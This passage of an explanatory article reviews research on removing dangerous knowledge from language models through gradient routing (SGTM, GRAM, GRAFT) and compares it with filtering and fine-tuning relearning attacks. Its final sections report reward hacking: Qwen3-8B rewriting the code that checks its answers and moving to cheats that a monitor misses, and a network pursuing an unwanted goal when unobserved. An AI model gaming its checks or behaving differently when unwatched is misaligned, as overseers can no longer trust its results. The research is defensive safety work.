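When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two counts, called leakage, was 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because it treats unlabelled Spanish like any other text. SGTM's leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

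These leakage figures are probably too low. Deleting components can make Spanish words extremely improbable even if the model retains information about how they fit together. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by retraining a constant added to each token's score, but they didn't do so when measuring leakage. Any loss caused by the deletion itself would make the model appear to retain less Spanish than it does.

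Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights with no mask applied. Spanish text would mostly change the reserved weights, and English text would mostly change the ordinary ones. But Spanish text would change the ordinary weights almost as strongly as English text would, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

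### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues ran a second experiment with real labelling errors. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier, and tried to remove knowledge of biology. A weak filter dropped the biology articles. A strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, since these contain some biology.

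At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its final performance on the neighbouring subjects was between theirs. It had evidently learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter dropped, and less of the biology in those articles ended up in its ordinary weights than with the weak filter. Its general performance was about what an ordinary model would reach with 5% or 6% less training.

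The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything.

| | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was as hard to reverse as strict filtering and seven times as hard as RMU. Because filtering is the usual standard for removal, this is good evidence that deleting the reserved weights removed most of the knowledge. But SGTM may have resisted relearning partly because the model was weaker in general. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they stopped early to match SGTM's general performance, and the two relearned biology at the same pace in the later stages.

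These models are too small to answer WMDP questions meaningfully, so all the results are reported as loss on text. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to share filtering's weakness when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

### One model with several removable parts

A developer may want to remove a subject for most users but keep it for a few. For example, a biosecurity laboratory may need a model with detailed knowledge of virology that the public version should lack. With data filtering, each combination of subjects requires a separate training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, that produces all the combinations from one run. The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

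GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to every neuron block for each subject that the developer may want to remove. If E₁ is the ordinary neuron block and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules, the block's output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where h is the input and each mask value m is 1 or 0. The developer sets these values when running the model. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens in each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module had about 49 million weights.

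| Training text | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Shared weights, plus one random module a fifth of the time | All active parts |
| One of the four domains | Shared weights and that domain's module | The module always, the shared weights half the time |

The shared weights include the attention heads and the ordinary neuron blocks. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes these weights as frozen while the model learns from text such as virology, but in the main experiment they were frozen only half the time. The shared weights therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn the four domains, so GRAM must depend partly on the modules having already learned what the shared weights would otherwise learn.

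With four modules, each on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues found that virology performance was no worse with all four modules on than with only the virology module on, although training had never used all four together. Their main comparison with filtered models covered five configurations, one with no extra domain and four with one domain each, and they did not train filtered models to match all 16.

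### How GRAM compares with filtering

Roland and colleagues measure performance by a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the standard model needed to reach this loss / its total training

The standard model is trained on all the data. If it reached a certain loss on virology text after 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps, another model with the same loss has a compute ratio of 0.6. In practice, the ratio never falls to zero after a subject is removed, because much of the skill needed to predict virology text is general English.

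In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio for one removed topic was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. The topics the model was meant to keep averaged 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. In the 800-million-weight model, GRAM also performed about as well as filtering on general text, kept domains and removed domains, and it needed a fifth as much training as five filtered models.

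To test whether the removal would last, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain and took the best result. They describe their test as modelling a limited attacker. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while the unlearning method MaxEnt lost most of its effect. Half a million tokens is about one-eightieth of the text from which the model originally learned each domain, and about one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used against filtering. SGTM's relearning test is better evidence that routing can withstand longer training, though it used a smaller model.

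Another comparison suggests that developers with good labels may not need routing. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, then trained a separate LoRA adapter, a set of small added matrices, for each domain. Deleting an adapter removes its domain, as deleting a module does, and the shared weights were never trained on that domain. This method did about as well as GRAM in the main tests, but worse when several adapters were on at once, which lowered performance in every domain.

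GRAM's advantage was clearer with incomplete labels. When the researchers hid half the labels, they kept all the modules active on unlabelled text and let every part learn from it. The compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA, which treated the unlabelled text as general. This is consistent with absorption, though Roland and colleagues say they have not investigated the cause directly. They also leave labelling errors that depend on the content of the text to future work. A real classifier is likely to miss the least typical documents, which a module trained on typical ones may absorb less well.

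### Larger models and production use

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with larger training sets for larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As size increased, models without a given domain fell further behind the standard model on that domain, and fine-tuning recovered less of the difference.

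The second trend is partly a result of the test's design. The attacker always had half a million tokens, while the standard model's training set grew with model size, so the attack data shrank relative to the training set. On the first trend, Roland and colleagues caution in their blog post that compute ratios are relative, and that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer worried that a model could help with a particular dangerous task would care more about the absolute level.

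Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's result on the domain it was meant to keep was unexpectedly high. They attribute this to their settings, and their graph also shows their guess at the correct value.

Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measure only how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a task. Roland and colleagues also do not know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. A product like Claude needs that training, which could move knowledge between the modules and the shared weights.

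### Choosing what to remove in advance

All three methods require developers to choose the subjects before training. If they recognise a dangerous subject later, no module contains it, so they must retrain the model or use one of the less durable methods for finished models. Filtering has the same limitation.

Developers could reserve modules for many subjects as a precaution. Using the children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text on those topics the same. Performance on removed topics rose modestly but stayed well below performance on the topics kept. Absorption also gives some protection when developers define a subject too narrowly. Neither extra modules nor absorption would help with a danger unrelated to any of the chosen subjects.

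### Overlapping and missing knowledge

Even a well-chosen subject may overlap with knowledge that the model should keep. Cloud and colleagues regard this as a reason to use routing. They argue that a filter broad enough to prevent a model from learning about biological weapons might make it useless for biology, whereas routing could in principle confine a narrower set of abilities. They add that removing an ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing might make this tradeoff more efficient. The Wikipedia results support this claim, since SGTM removed more biology than strict filtering and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

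None of these experiments separated dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge within one subject. GRAM's virology module contains whatever was learned from the virology papers, including what a vaccine researcher would need. Under GRAM, a company would handle this overlap by giving trusted users the whole module, which helps only if the company can identify them. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or GRAM to separate.

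A capable model might also deduce the knowledge that was removed, as a reader objected when Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong. One reply was that removal would still be useful. If someone had to give a model large amounts of virology before it could derive anything dangerous, the developer of a private model could watch for such prompts and intervene. Even without monitoring, the attacker would have to pay to process all that text.

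This is a reasonable defence for models that only their developer can run, but nobody monitors prompts to a model with public weights. Getting an answer may also take less effort than the reply suggests. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, a single abstract was enough for the model to answer a question, although the abstract contained the answer. None of these tests measures how much a stronger model could derive from general biology alone.

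### Traits without a labelled data set

Virology papers are fairly easy to collect, but no comparable collection exists for a trait such as deceptiveness. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering can prevent such traits. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without special knowledge. If so, a module that imitates filtering would also fail to prevent those tendencies.

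Gradient routing can also use labels for what a model does during training, so it doesn't need a collection of texts. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to move around a grid with wanted and unwanted goals, but they could only sometimes see which kind it had reached. Ordinary training on these partial observations taught the network to avoid the unwanted goal when it was being observed and pursue it otherwise. With routing, each observed success trained only the part of the network assigned to that kind of goal. When only the part for the wanted goal was used, routing did as well with 5% of goals observed as the other methods did with 30%.

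*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) extends gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model gets high training scores in ways its developers did not intend. The method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a finished model and freezes the original weights. When a monitor flags an answer as a hack, training updates only the "forget" set. All other answers update both sets, and the developers delete the forget set at the end. Because the monitor does not affect the score, evading it does not give the model a higher one.

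In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the code that checked its solution, so it could cheat by changing that code. The monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat. Penalising flagged answers stopped that kind of cheating, but the model then cheated in another way on about 26% of puzzles. After GRAFT, cheating of all kinds was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Absorption probably contributed little to this result, because while the forget set was in place, the model already got full reward from the kind of cheating the monitor recognised, so the other kinds never developed.

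In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, with a fifth of those hacks labelled. They then explicitly told each model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30% of the tasks. The original weights had not changed, so whatever led the untrained model to cheat was still present in the GRAFT model, and the remaining added neurons must have been suppressing it. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had similarly low rates of cheating. The researchers trained only one model with each method.

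Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. Shilov and colleagues had found that unlabelled Spanish produced stronger gradients in the forget set, but in Ward and colleagues' exploratory tests, unlabelled hacks did not clearly do the same. They also warn that GRAFT fails if what the forget set learns from detected hacks does not carry over to undetected ones. To use GRAFT against deceptiveness, developers would need a monitor that reliably catches at least some real cases, and those cases would have to resemble the ones it misses.
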